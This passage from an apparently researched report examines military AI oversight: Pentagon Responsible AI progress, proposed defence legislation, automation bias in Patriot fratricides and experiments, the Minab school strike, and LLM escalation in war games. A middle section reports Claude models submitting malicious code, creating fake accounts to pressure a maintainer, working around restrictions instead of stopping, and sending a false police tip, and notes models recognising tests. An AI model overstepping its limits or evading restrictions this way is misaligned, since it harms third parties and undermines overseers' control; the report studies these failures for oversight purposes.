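The Pentagon is also behind on Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. By April 2026 it had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, or 55%, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Its target for 2025 was 76%. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that the working group that coordinates the effort didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told auditors that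 during the gap they had run into problems they could have helped each other with.

Completed tasks are a poor measure of safety, since a finished policy document doesn't make a model more accurate. The auditors got a better idea of actual practice by asking ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. For four of the ten, officials said that none of the requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and for three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Monitoring matters most for models that change after the first test. Ten cases can't represent all 378, however.

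### What Congress has proposed

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that includes rules for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Officials could not use AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, though they could still use it to help choose nuclear targets.

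The draft would also put the directive's review process into law, so a future secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. But the new duties would have little effect without more testers. The draft relies on the operational test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, and the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The House passed its own defence bill on July 22. The House committee's version required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but gave it more discretion. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two bills, but the text still needed final votes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small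 drones.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill to regulate companies that supply AI models to the Pentagon under deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, and report past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

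Under the bill, a company would have seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model after discovering that the problem was "material". The company would therefore have some control over when the seven days began, and they would never begin for an incident that nobody noticed. The bill would still give the Pentagon information that it can't get by testing a finished model, such as problems that appeared during training.

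### People who trust the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The best-known military examples come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

On March 23 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The system received no valid identification signal from the aircraft, and the crew had no working link to other units that might have corrected the mistake. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

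On April 2 another Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but had not decided to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were some 60 Patriot units, so the system had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Because it comes from combat, this is strong evidence of how people behave under pressure. The Patriot's software was nothing like a language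 model, but a crew with a minute to decide would find either equally hard to check.

Experiments can separate the effect of an AI's advice from everything else that happens in a war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. They briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which. After each answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

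The volunteers were not soldiers, and the task was designed to leave them unsure. A trained analyst with a clear picture would probably defer less. The result is still troubling because the volunteers had committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. Officials who rely on a human check often assume that an independent first judgement will protect against such deference.

Knowing more about AI seems to help people judge when to trust it, though knowing only a little may not. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make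 some of them less careful. Practice with a system's mistakes would probably work better than a general lecture on AI.

The number of wrong targets that get through depends on how carefully reviewers check the software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 13,000 recommendations, matching the number of American strikes in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran, and 1% of them, or 130, are wrong. Reviewers who check carefully and catch 90% of the errors would miss 13, while reviewers who merely approve each recommendation would miss all 130.

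| Share of recommendations that reviewers really check | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13 |
| 50% | About 72 |
| 10% | About 118 |

All three rows describe a system with a "human in the loop", so the phrase is little evidence of safety unless someone measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. A military could do this by inserting known errors into exercises.

Interface design can also make people check an AI's advice more carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people wait for the advice, ask for it or answer first themselves. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but people liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the result is only weak evidence about targeting. Such designs would also use up some of the time that militaries adopt AI to save.

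### The school in Minab

The worst known mistake of the Iran campaign was a missile strike that killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. They had been attacking a neighbouring naval base and used old intelligence that still showed the school building as part of it.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. Planners used Maven and Claude in the campaign, but that doesn't show that either system proposed this target, ranked it or supplied its coordinates. People could have made the same mistake with the same outdated records. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building, partly because their databases showed the embassy at its old address.

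AI could still have contributed in a less obvious way. If software puts together a target list in minutes, its users may assume it has also checked whether the information is current. Testing the model alone would miss this problem, because a model can correctly rank the targets it receives and still pass on a school that someone wrongly recorded as a barracks. Testers would have to examine the whole process, from the age of the satellite images to the officer's approval.

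The Senate committee's proposed records of target selection would help investigators see whether the software had recommended the building, how old its information was, and how long a person had spent looking at it. Software could also be programmed not to list a target without a recent image. That would cost little to try, though nobody has published evidence of how many mistakes it would prevent.

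### Models that take actions nobody wanted

An AI agent can act by itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless a person acts on it. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking task, with internet access and with its safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

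Its researchers then replayed the situation to find out why, and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model did not attack less often when they told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. That a model can state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule while pursuing a goal, and a test made up only of questions would have missed the problem.

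*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder cases from Anthropic's own work, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a smaller Claude model sent a false tip to a police website, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

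These incidents don't show how often military agents would misbehave, because the British test had fewer safeguards than an ordinary product and secret military networks have no open connection to the internet. But a closed network can still have internal restrictions, such as limits on who may see certain files or send orders. An agent that gets around such limits could do damage without leaving the network.

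Restricting access is the most dependable safeguard, because it works whatever the model tries to do. An agent that only summarises reports doesn't need permission to send messages or change files. Better training may also help. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. Monitoring is also needed, and the delay over the police tip suggests that companies still miss things.

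### Escalation in simulated crises

Commanders might also ask a model what to do in a confrontation with a nuclear power. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

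At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The games are good evidence that these models could plan, bluff and threaten, and that a small change in the rules could alter their behaviour, but poor evidence of how likely a real nuclear war is. The models had only the information in the game, and their choices had no real consequences. Payne did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell from the 95% figure whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. All three models are also out of date.

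Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models imitating them. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted considerably when the scenario changed. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. These earlier studies support Payne's general finding, but they are not direct replications because they used weaker models and different rules.

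Users may be able to reduce a language model's tendency to escalate without retraining it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an existing war game design, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. The result is encouraging for planning staff who have time to set up a model carefully, but it also means that a hurried or badly worded request could push the model's advice towards escalation. Officials are most likely to be in a hurry during a real crisis.

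No government has announced that it lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so these studies are mainly relevant to models that advise leaders. A president might reject a single aggressive recommendation, but if the intelligence summary, the options and the forecast of the enemy's reaction all came from the same model, advisers might mistake its repeated bias for independent agreement. Staff could guard against this by having people write some of the options without AI. They could also run the same crisis through several models with different deadlines and wording, and treat advice that changed between runs as unreliable.
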